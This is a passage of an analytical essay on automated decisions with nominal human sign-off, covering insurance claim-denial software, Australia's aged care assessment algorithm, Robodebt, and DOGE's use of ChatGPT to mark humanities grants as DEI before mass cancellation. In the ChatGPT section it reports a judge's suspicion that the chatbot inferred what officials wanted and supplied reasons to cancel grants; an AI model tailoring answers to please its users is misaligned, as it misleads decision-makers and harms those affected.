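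The court has not yet certified a class, so the case still formally concerns only the named plaintiffs. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The trial may come later, because at a hearing on 1 September she extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit. Three years after STAT's reports, neither court has ruled on what the software did.

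### Batch signatures at Cigna and contractors paid from savings

Cigna, by contrast, used software to group claims for its doctors to reject together. The program, PxDx, picks out claims where the diagnosis doesn't match the procedure. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total.

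Cigna answered that PxDx is simple sorting technology, that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the check happens after treatment. That timing does distinguish it from naviHealth, whose patients may have to leave a nursing home. But a patient can still get a bill, and the difference matters little to someone who can't pay it. A doctor adds little to matching codes, so an insurer could reasonably let software do it and say so. Using a doctor's name is harder to defend, because it suggests a medical judgement that nobody can make in 1.2 seconds. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in a suit over these denials asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of three million people.

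At Cigna, the time spent per case is enough to show that no doctor weighed the individual claim. At naviHealth, a coordinator might spend an hour on a patient, know her well, and still send her case to a medical director because of the target. Rules that require a minimum review time would therefore prohibit Cigna's arrangement but not naviHealth's.

Traditional Medicare, which has long required advance approval for few services, is testing a model that gives reviewing companies a direct financial incentive to deny requests. Since January 2026, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies have reviewed requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for a short list of procedures, such as certain knee operations and skin substitutes. The Medicare agency pays them a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality. Under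 the model's terms, only a licensed clinician may find that a request fails Medicare's criteria.

If its share were 10%, a hypothetical figure, a contractor would earn $800 by refusing an $8,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. The quality adjustment and the prospect of losing the contract may offset some of that incentive. But the clinician works for the company that earns the $800, and only a refusal requires her signature. How the contractor evaluates its clinicians will matter more than the signature requirement, and the Medicare agency could ask for those evaluation rules as a condition of payment.

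### What agreement with software reveals about staff

An employer has good reasons to log when staff depart from a prediction. Some coordinators may extend stays because they dislike arguments with families, and patients with the same injury shouldn't get different care depending on who handles their file. A log can also reveal a reviewer who agrees with the software in every case and never opens the medical notes.

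As with the Spanish police, the agreement rate alone doesn't show who is careful. Suppose one coordinator's patients leave within a day of the predicted date 95% of the time and another's only 80%. The second may be lenient, or she may have more patients who live alone on a third floor. To find out, the company would have to assign patients at random, or at least compare similar caseloads, and then look at what happened after discharge. If the second coordinator's patients return to hospital less often, her deviations from the prediction are probably justified. The company would need to log the prediction she saw, the length of stay she thought right, her reason and the later outcome.

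The same log is the company's best means of finding faults in the software. If coordinators keep extending the stays of stroke patients, the predictions for stroke patients are probably too short. A target for agreement destroys this information. Let $n$ be the number of days a coordinator thinks a patient needs, $p$ the predicted number, and $k$ the weight that fear of missing the target leads her to give the prediction, from 0 to 1. The actual stay $s$ is then $(1-k)n + kp$, and its distance from the prediction is

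$$s - p = (1-k)(n-p)$$

If a patient needs 24 days and the software predicts 16, a coordinator under no pressure produces a gap of eight days, which is the software's full error. With $k$ at 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.8 days, and the prediction looks excellent to a manager. A small gap can mean that the software is right or that staff are afraid, and the stronger the target, the harder it is to tell which from the figures. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being informative once people have to meet it.

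The error can also pass into later versions. If the company retrains the software on the resulting stays, the next prediction for such a patient is 16.8 days, and after five rounds it is still about 4.7 days too short. Without the target, one round would have corrected it. Staff may also get around the target less visibly. When coordinators enter a patient's condition into the tool, they can describe her as slightly frailer to get a longer prediction. That may help the patient, but it leaves the company with false medical data as well as a false agreement rate.

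Requiring a minimum number of overrides would fail for the same reason, since staff would override whichever cases were easiest to justify. A better test is for senior clinicians to judge a random sample of files without seeing the prediction or the coordinator's decision, and to evaluate the coordinator by how often her decisions match their judgments. This costs more than tracking a percentage on a dashboard, and the senior clinicians will sometimes be wrong. But if the software starts predicting stays that are too short, a coordinator who notices will score well for disagreeing with it.

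## Aged care in Australia: assessors who cannot change the result

Since 1 November 2025, assessors in Australia have interviewed older people who apply for government-funded help at home and entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets her priority in the queue. The assessor may not raise or lower either result, even if she thinks it is plainly wrong. Spanish police officers, by contrast, may raise a woman's risk level, and a naviHealth coordinator who disagreed with the software could extend a patient's stay, at some risk to her job.

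The Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning and food preparation so that people can stay out of nursing homes. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs it and hires other organisations to do the assessments. The five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. About 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

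### From the interview to the funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) describes the assessment form screen by screen. Assessors ask about medical conditions, mobility, memory, mood, social life and safety at home. Some answers open further questions or one of 11 clinically validated tests. For example, more questions appear if a woman isn't managing her incontinence, and an assessor without clinical training must involve a clinical supervisor to complete them. On every page the assessor ticks a box to confirm that the information is correct. The assessor sees the result only after finalising the form, which locks it.

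For home support, the result is one of eight funding levels, a place in a separate and more basic programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible. Emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe an algorithm with three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her present help meets her needs. Two women who can't shower alone are alike on the first layer but differ on the second if only one has a husband who helps her every morning. The third layer consists of "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar scores. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, which is a set of regression equations, or formulas with weights estimated from past cases.

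The assessor can also type notes in her own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them, so a fact that appears only in the notes can't affect the person's funding. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the notes help her write the support plan, which sets out which services would suit the person.

| Stage | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Gathering | The assessor, in an interview that can take up to three hours |
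| Analysing | Software |
| Choosing | Software sets the level and priority; the assessor writes the support plan |
| Acting | A second official, the assessment delegate, approves the result |

A delegate must approve every result, so a human is formally involved, but the delegate can't choose another level, and withholding approval would leave the applicant with nothing. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that when Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a senior official, answered that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the form as their training requires. She described the assessor's decision as being "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. That description fits poorly with Australian case law, under which a decision is expected to involve a mental process of reaching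 a conclusion.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the delegate has formal authority over the approval but almost no real authority over the amount. Whoever wrote the criteria and estimated the weights has that real authority.

### What one level is worth

*What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the Australian care platform Mable, lists the annual budgets that applied from 1 November 2025. The last column gives the difference from the level below.

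| Level | Annual budget (A$) | Step up from the level below (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731 | – |
| 2 | 16,034 | 5,303 |
| 3 | 21,966 | 5,931 |
| 4 | 29,696 | 7,731 |
| 5 | 39,697 | 10,001 |
| 6 | 48,114 | 8,417 |
| 7 | 58,148 | 10,034 |
| 8 | 78,106 | 19,958 |

If the algorithm places someone one level too low, she loses between a sixth and a third of the budget she should have each year until somebody corrects the error. If it places her one level too high, the same sum goes to help she doesn't need while others wait.

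The priority algorithm has had less attention than the funding algorithm, though its errors can cost more. Social Mag, a French news site, recounts a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A person at level 5 who receives nothing during a ten-month wait misses about A$33,000 of care. Someone placed at level 4 instead of level 5 would take more than three years to lose as much. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026 and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help.

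### An override that the software offers and the law forbids

Assessors had expected to be able to change the tool's results. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that a May 2025 guide for the workforce let them accept or adjust those results. The department changed its guidance just before the new system began. In its talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations, it said assessors would have to accept the tool's result for ongoing home support. They could still override it to recommend a nursing home or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care.

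The assessor's screen hardly changed and still shows two buttons, "accept" and "override". The software lets her replace one ongoing level with another, but the user guide says she must not do this and that delegates must not approve it if she does. The department planned to monitor use of the override button and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

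The legal basis for the ban is less obvious than the guide suggests. The department relies on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, but Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that this section doesn't mention overriding. The senator sits on the committee that examined the Rules and said that nothing had suggested to its members that such a ban would follow. Even if he is right about the wording, the section may still prevent overrides. If a rule defines each level by fixed criteria, an official who finds that a person meets the criteria for level 4 has no power to award level 5, even if the rule doesn't mention overriding.

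It is also unclear when anyone decided to remove the override. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had removed it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That would be about a year before the guide that promised an override. Perhaps the guide was written without knowledge of the change, or perhaps the department had not yet worked out what its own Rules would mean. The Ombudsman later gave an explanation close to the second.

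### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of access to home support, gave the Senate inquiry the government's reasons. He said that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of the packages assessors approved were at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He added that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up, partly because some people had received more than they needed.

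The first figure is a serious argument, because differences in need could explain some of the gap between 25% and 60% but probably not all of it. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people can't use a package if no local provider has staff to send. When critics pointed to a later underspend of A$1.4 billion, Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to HeadTopics. The American bail research also gives the government some support, since Angelova and colleagues found that most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have.

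Without the override, the same answers now always produce the same level, but two assessors may still give different answers about the same person. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, where an assessor can't watch someone get out of a chair. The Council of Elders, which advises the government, reported in its February 2026 *Meeting Communique* that inconsistent training was leading to differing assessments. The department could measure the problem by having two assessors separately assess each of a few hundred people and comparing the levels.

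Consistency can also make errors worse for people whom the formula fits badly. Let $b$ be the average number of levels by which the results for a group miss what its members need, and $s$ the spread of the results around that average. The mean squared error for the group is

$$b^2 + s^2$$

An algorithm reduces the spread $s$, and an override is supposed to reduce the bias $b$. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessors with full discretion are right on average with a spread of one level, which gives an error of 1 for every applicant. The algorithm is right on average for 95% of applicants, with a spread of half a level and an error of 0.25. For the other 5%, who have rapidly worsening illnesses, it is two levels too low with the same spread, and its error is 4.25. The algorithm's average error across all applicants is 0.45, less than half the assessors' error, but its error for the people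 in greatest danger is more than four times theirs.

If assessors overrode only those 5%, the average error would fall to about 0.29. If they also overrode a fifth of the ordinary cases, it would rise again to 0.43, erasing nearly all the benefit. Much of the Australian dispute is about which pattern is more realistic. The government expects assessors to use an override widely and generously, while its critics expect them to use it only for obvious mistakes.

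Some people clearly belong to the 5%. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that on 3 June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Ageing Australia, an association of care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples show that errors occur, but not how often, because they are a collection of complaints.

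### What the trials tested

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing usually answers doubts about accuracy by saying that it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data and has released its report. Taylor Fry judged whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments, with a person still making the final decision. It said its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It also advised the department to validate the data further and not to rely on Taylor Fry's opinion alone.

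The review also noted gaps in the data. Assessors used the tests for incontinence and depression with fewer than 3% of participants, probably because few people met the conditions for them. They hardly used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Of 22,002 assessments, 3% is about 660 people at most, and far fewer at any one funding level, so estimates for people with such problems are likely to be less reliable than the total suggests.

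*Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a Hindustan Times article first published by The Conversation, raises a more basic objection to how the tool was built. The best method is to record what care people with different needs receive and whether it turns out well. The developers instead had experts estimate from the answers on the form how much support a person would need, and experts disagree. No public study shows that the resulting levels predict the care people go on to need.

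Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at its conversion into a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection conflicts with the government's position less than it seems to. The earlier trials had included an override and the assessors' notes, so they may have shown that the form was a good aid to judgement, but they couldn't show that it could replace judgement, because no one had tried that yet.

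### Nearly a thousand requests for review

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests in the roughly seven months between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly tenfold.

Requests are still rare. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and fewer than one in a thousand led to a request that year. If assessments continued at the same pace, the new rate is still below one in a hundred. The rise is too large to dismiss, but some of it may be due to publicity, or to a new programme that gave people more to dispute.

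The share of decisions changed depends heavily on which requests are counted. Officials told the Senate inquiry in 2026 that the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. By early June it had finalised 606. It had upheld the decision in 92 of these and changed it or set it aside in 132. Applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, 102 had no legal standing, and the other 65 have no listed outcome. The 132 decisions changed or set aside represent 22% of all finalised requests, but 59% of the 224 in which the department is known to have upheld, changed or set aside the decision.

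As with the American insurance appeals, even the 59% isn't an error rate, and some disputes may have concerned matters other than the funding level. The figure also misses errors in the formula, because a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria can correct a wrong answer on the form but presumably can't correct a formula that gives dementia too little weight. If the form is accurate but the formula is wrong, the applicant loses her review and the case counts in the statistics as a correct decision.

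### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October.

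Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life, a newspaper in New South Wales, quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also wrote that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not understand them.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Anderson thought the public explanations didn't show how answers turn into results, and that he called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had argued in an internal email that the algorithm was *not* a black box, because outside experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because a regression equation is simple enough to check, but only for people who have it. The department published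 information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

He also found that the trials and consultations the department cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage, reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. This last finding weakens the government's case because an assessor's competence at entering answers matters more when those answers are her only influence on the result.

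Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. His report is good evidence that the department couldn't justify its confidence in the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool is more or less accurate than the assessors it overrules. The government has announced an independent review that may answer this, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the algorithm began to set people's funding.

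Anderson's main recommendation, out of ten, is a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which doesn't commit it to any action, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. Anderson can't make the department comply, so any consequences have to come from Parliament or the minister.

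### Returned forms, escalated cases and a stalled bill

The government had already begun to restore human involvement in the decision when the report appeared. From 29 June 2026 delegates could return a finalised form to the assessor for amendment, as The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports. The assessor changes the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees both results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies".

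The change lets assessors correct honest mistakes, which the locked form had preserved. It also tempts them to adjust their answers to reach the level they want, which they couldn't do when the form locked before the result appeared. An assessor may now learn that the result is level 4, believe that the woman needs level 5, and look for an answer she could reasonably have given differently. The department has also begun to show assessors how answers contribute to results, which makes such an answer easier to find. As at naviHealth, the data would then not show that the assessor had disagreed with the result, and the department has already used more than 200,000 assessments to revise the algorithm. It couldn't tell the Senate inquiry how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, so it was short of information about disagreement.

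A second route is due to open in January 2027. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised it on 2 July. A delegate who thinks a result is wrong will be able to refer the case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who will have discretion to decide differently. The government announced further details on 16 October and says the route is for exceptional circumstances. Rae expects it to help a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs".

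This arrangement is much like the one in the hypothetical housing office where a supervisor must sign, except that the supervisor is at the top of a federal department. If delegates referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the System Governor would receive 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day, and would have to hand most of them to staff. Those staff would know applicants only from their files, whereas assessors have visited them at home. But a small central team would see many unusual cases together and could notice that the tool keeps failing people with the same disease. Whether the route does much good will depend on how long a referral takes and whether delegates who make many of them get into trouble.

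On the day of Rae's promise, the Senate passed a bill from the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock that would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understates a person's needs or priority. Only Labor voted against it. Like the Spanish police, assessors could move a case only towards more protection. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to a new assessment, and decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used.

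Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waiting times by around five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated, and a rough calculation suggests that the cost estimate depends on a large number of overrides. An average step between levels is worth about A$9,600 a year, so moving all 390,000 recipients up one level would cost about A$3.7 billion a year. If the estimate covers four years, its lower end corresponds to roughly 40% of recipients going up a level. That could happen if assessors became very generous, or if the algorithm were underestimating needs on a large scale. In the second case, the cost would also be an argument for the bill.

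The bill has stalled in the House of Representatives, where Labor moved to shut down debate, Aged Care Insite reports. In November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home made 19 recommendations in an interim report, and again called for a law allowing clinicians to override the algorithms at the point of assessment, which they still cannot do.

### Robodebt and the cancelled jobseeker payments

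Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and reclaimed alleged overpayments from welfare recipients. Its software took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to owe money. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before, or it stood. In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that averaging couldn't legally prove a debt. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and referred several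 people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. A public service investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The code's penalties didn't apply to those who had already left, including two former department heads. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

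The second failure concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, which checks whether jobseekers meet conditions such as attending appointments and looking for work. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but no one built that discretion into the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The Ombudsman's first report put the number of cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 at 964, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). The Ombudsman found them unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments*. He also found that the government had taken too long to act on advice that they were unlawful, according to *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025), a statement from the welfare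 advocacy group ACOSS. In its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the employment department (DEWR) accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations. A separate review that month examined whether the department could trace the rules in its software back to the law, but it left out partner agencies' systems and decisions by staff, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). The Ombudsman's second report on the cancellations followed in December.

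The aged care software has an override button, but the law doesn't let anyone use it for funding levels. The jobseekers had the opposite problem, because their law provided for a human judgement that the software left out. Comparing the code with the statute would have exposed the unlawful cancellations in their case. In aged care, the same check would show that the algorithm does what the Rules require, so the objection is to the Rules. That also makes it harder for an applicant to win in court, because she can't argue, as Robodebt's victims could, that the formula has no basis in law.

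### Disability insurance and a federal framework

Disability support is moving in a similar direction. The National Disability Insurance Scheme plans to use computer-guided tools to generate people's budgets after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A 2026 disability insurance bill deals with the automation of *evaluative* decisions, which require someone to weigh circumstances. Deciding whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", the test in disability insurance law, is evaluative, unlike checking whether a person has turned 65, which software can do from a birth date.

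The aged care Rules show how a government can automate an evaluation without appearing to. Two good clinicians may differ on how much help someone needs at home. But once the Rules define level 4 by a set of scores, the official only has to establish the scores, because the evaluation was made when the criteria and weights were chosen. A safeguard that covers only decisions labelled evaluative could therefore miss a system like the IAT. A more reliable safeguard would be to check whether anyone who has met the applicant may set a different budget, and on what grounds.

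The Royal Commission on Robodebt had recommended that all federal agencies give people affected by automated decisions a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended that a separate body monitor and audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a federal framework in November 2024, but Anderson found two years later that the health department complied with neither recommendation. If it had, an applicant could have found out why the algorithm placed her at level 4, and an auditor could have tested whether people like her usually need more, although neither could have moved her to level 5.

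## American humanities grants cancelled after a chatbot's yes or no

In March 2025, Justin Fox, an American official in his twenties, began classifying humanities grants using a spreadsheet and a single question to ChatGPT. About three weeks later, he and a colleague cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. By comparison, Australia's health department ran a three-month trial and hired consultants to review the data before its algorithm set anyone's funding.

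The money came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which Congress created in 1965 to support research, writing, museums and archives. Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up inside his executive office in January 2025 to cut spending. Judge Colleen McMahon used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what they did in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. On 7 May 2026, she declared the cancellations unlawful.

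An application to the NEH normally goes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council before the chairman decides. The agency had almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

### From staff ratings to termination notices

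On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and environmental justice, and funding for what he called gender ideology. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. The ratings did not by themselves cancel any grants, but Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, later testified that they were meant to identify grants for potential termination.

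Before he and Cavanaugh first met McDonald on 12 March, Fox had separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Neither man had experience of government or of awarding grants. Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet on 13 March. They read its short project descriptions and checked how much money was left, but did not open the applications.

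Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT one description at a time and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings in the lists he gave McDonald.

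DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them between 1 and 3 April from an email address outside the NEH. Recipients of one version learnt that the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar whose project ChatGPT had misclassified could not have known there was a classification to contest.

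| Stage | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Gathering | NEH staff compiled short descriptions; nobody consulted the applications |
| Analysing | Staff ratings, Fox's keyword searches and ChatGPT |
| Choosing | Fox and Cavanaugh, according to the court |
| Acting | DOGE sent the notices in McDonald's name |

### How the question shaped the answers

Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how it understood the term. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry pressed American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added "#DEI". The explanation does not connect the project with diversity, equity or inclusion. If Fox had given a definition, readers could have checked the explanation against it.

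The words "at all" made the question much broader. A whaling museum wanted to build a pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton, and its description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT gave that promise as its reason for answering "Yes". This is a silly way to describe the project, but the answer is defensible because the question asked about any relation to DEI, and one adjective is enough for that.

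A little arithmetic shows how quickly such a question collects positives. Suppose a description touches on eight themes, and each has a one-in-five chance of seeming related to DEI. If the themes are independent, the chance that at least one seems related is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

A question about the project's *main* purpose would have produced far fewer positives from the same descriptions.

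The missing files made such errors harder to catch. The museum's full application might have shown whether "inclusive" referred to wheelchair access, ticket prices or the content of the exhibition, but neither ChatGPT nor the two officials had it. The required format was also a problem because a language model writes its text in order. Unless it works through the case beforehand, it writes "Yes" first and then an explanation that only has to be consistent with that answer.

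McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and so supplied them. That is possible, but the explanations alone can't establish it, and ChatGPT answered "No" to some descriptions. A direct test would be to resubmit the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question, and count how many answers change.

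### The chairman's name and DOGE's decision

By statute, the NEH chairman has the power to award grants, so McDonald had the formal authority. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. But he had noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April, he emailed Fox that projects whose rationale showed no DEI component should keep their funding, but conceded that "it's your decision".

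Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald nevertheless testified that he had been the "final decider". If true, this would have given the government a much better defence, since an agency head may take advice from anyone. McMahon did not believe it. McDonald could not overrule DOGE's choices or explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

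The chairman's signature alone would have proved little about whether he had made the decision himself, because NEH chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. But those recommendations followed an expert review of the applications, and the chairman was free to reject them. In April 2025, his objections did not change the outcome.

McDonald is only partly a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. His name was on letters he had not written, about choices he had tried to change. But he knew the lists contained bad reasons and let DOGE use his name anyway. He testified that the aim had been to "start afresh" with "a clean slate" after the Biden years. The staff who told grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards were closer to Elish's description, since they had to face the recipients and at least one of them had not realised it was happening.

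### How much depended on ChatGPT

A "No" from ChatGPT appears to have given a grant little protection. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation. Of those cancelled, 1,057 were marked as DEI and about 420 were not. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

If all the cancelled grants dated from the Biden years and none of the 40 survivors had a DEI mark, then about 460 grants were unmarked, and DOGE cancelled 91% of them anyway. Had the marked grants survived at the same rate, about 92 more would have kept their funding. That is a substantial number of projects, but only about 6% of the cancellations. ChatGPT presumably accounts for fewer than 92, because some of the marks came from staff ratings.

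Officials seem to have chosen most of the outcome before ChatGPT classified anything. Wolfson did recall that the criteria grew from DEI to anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities, and the estimate above would be too low if they grew because ChatGPT found so many DEI grants. But on the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million still unpaid, which he thought could "presumably be clawed back".

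ChatGPT's larger contribution was to supply written reasons quickly. One person spending half an hour on each of 1,477 applications would have needed about 18 working weeks. Fox needed a reason for each grant in a fraction of that time, and it didn't matter for his purpose whether the reason was good. McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

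### The government's argument and the court's answer

In court, the government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It also described Fox's use of the tool as modest, a way to bring out context and inform the rationales. These arguments conflict, because if ChatGPT only informed Fox, then Fox made the classifications. Even if ChatGPT made them, the government had assigned it the task and acted on the results.

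McMahon held the government responsible in either case. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had also defended ChatGPT's classifications under oath. It had marked a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI, and Fox agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race".

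She ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint or political associations. NEH grants fund the recipients' own speech, and DOGE had cancelled them for a perceived link to DEI or to the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.
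- **Lack of authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, and an executive order could not supply it.

The government's strongest general argument was that a newly elected administration could set new priorities. McMahon accepted this for future grants, within the limits of the statute. But Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation.

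None of the three grounds prohibits officials from using a chatbot. Even if Fox had read every application himself, DOGE would have lacked authority, and cancelling grants for their viewpoint would have been unconstitutional. ChatGPT mattered most to the equal protection claim, because hundreds of its one-sentence explanations named a race, a sex or another protected trait. Those explanations left much more evidence than an official would by rejecting a project without giving a reason.

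McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test in American law for a badly reasoned agency decision. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that she could hear that claim, and the plaintiffs had won without it. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency acts lawfully if it has the authority to cancel grants and does not discriminate, but relies on unchecked chatbot answers.

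### What the plaintiffs won

The evidence about ChatGPT came out only because the plaintiffs kept demanding it. The government first produced 27 documents, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. In July 2025, before she had seen these, she had ruled that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to show that DOGE lacked authority. The emails and depositions changed her assessment. In Bovens's terms, the court could hold the agency to account only once it could question the people who had made the choices.

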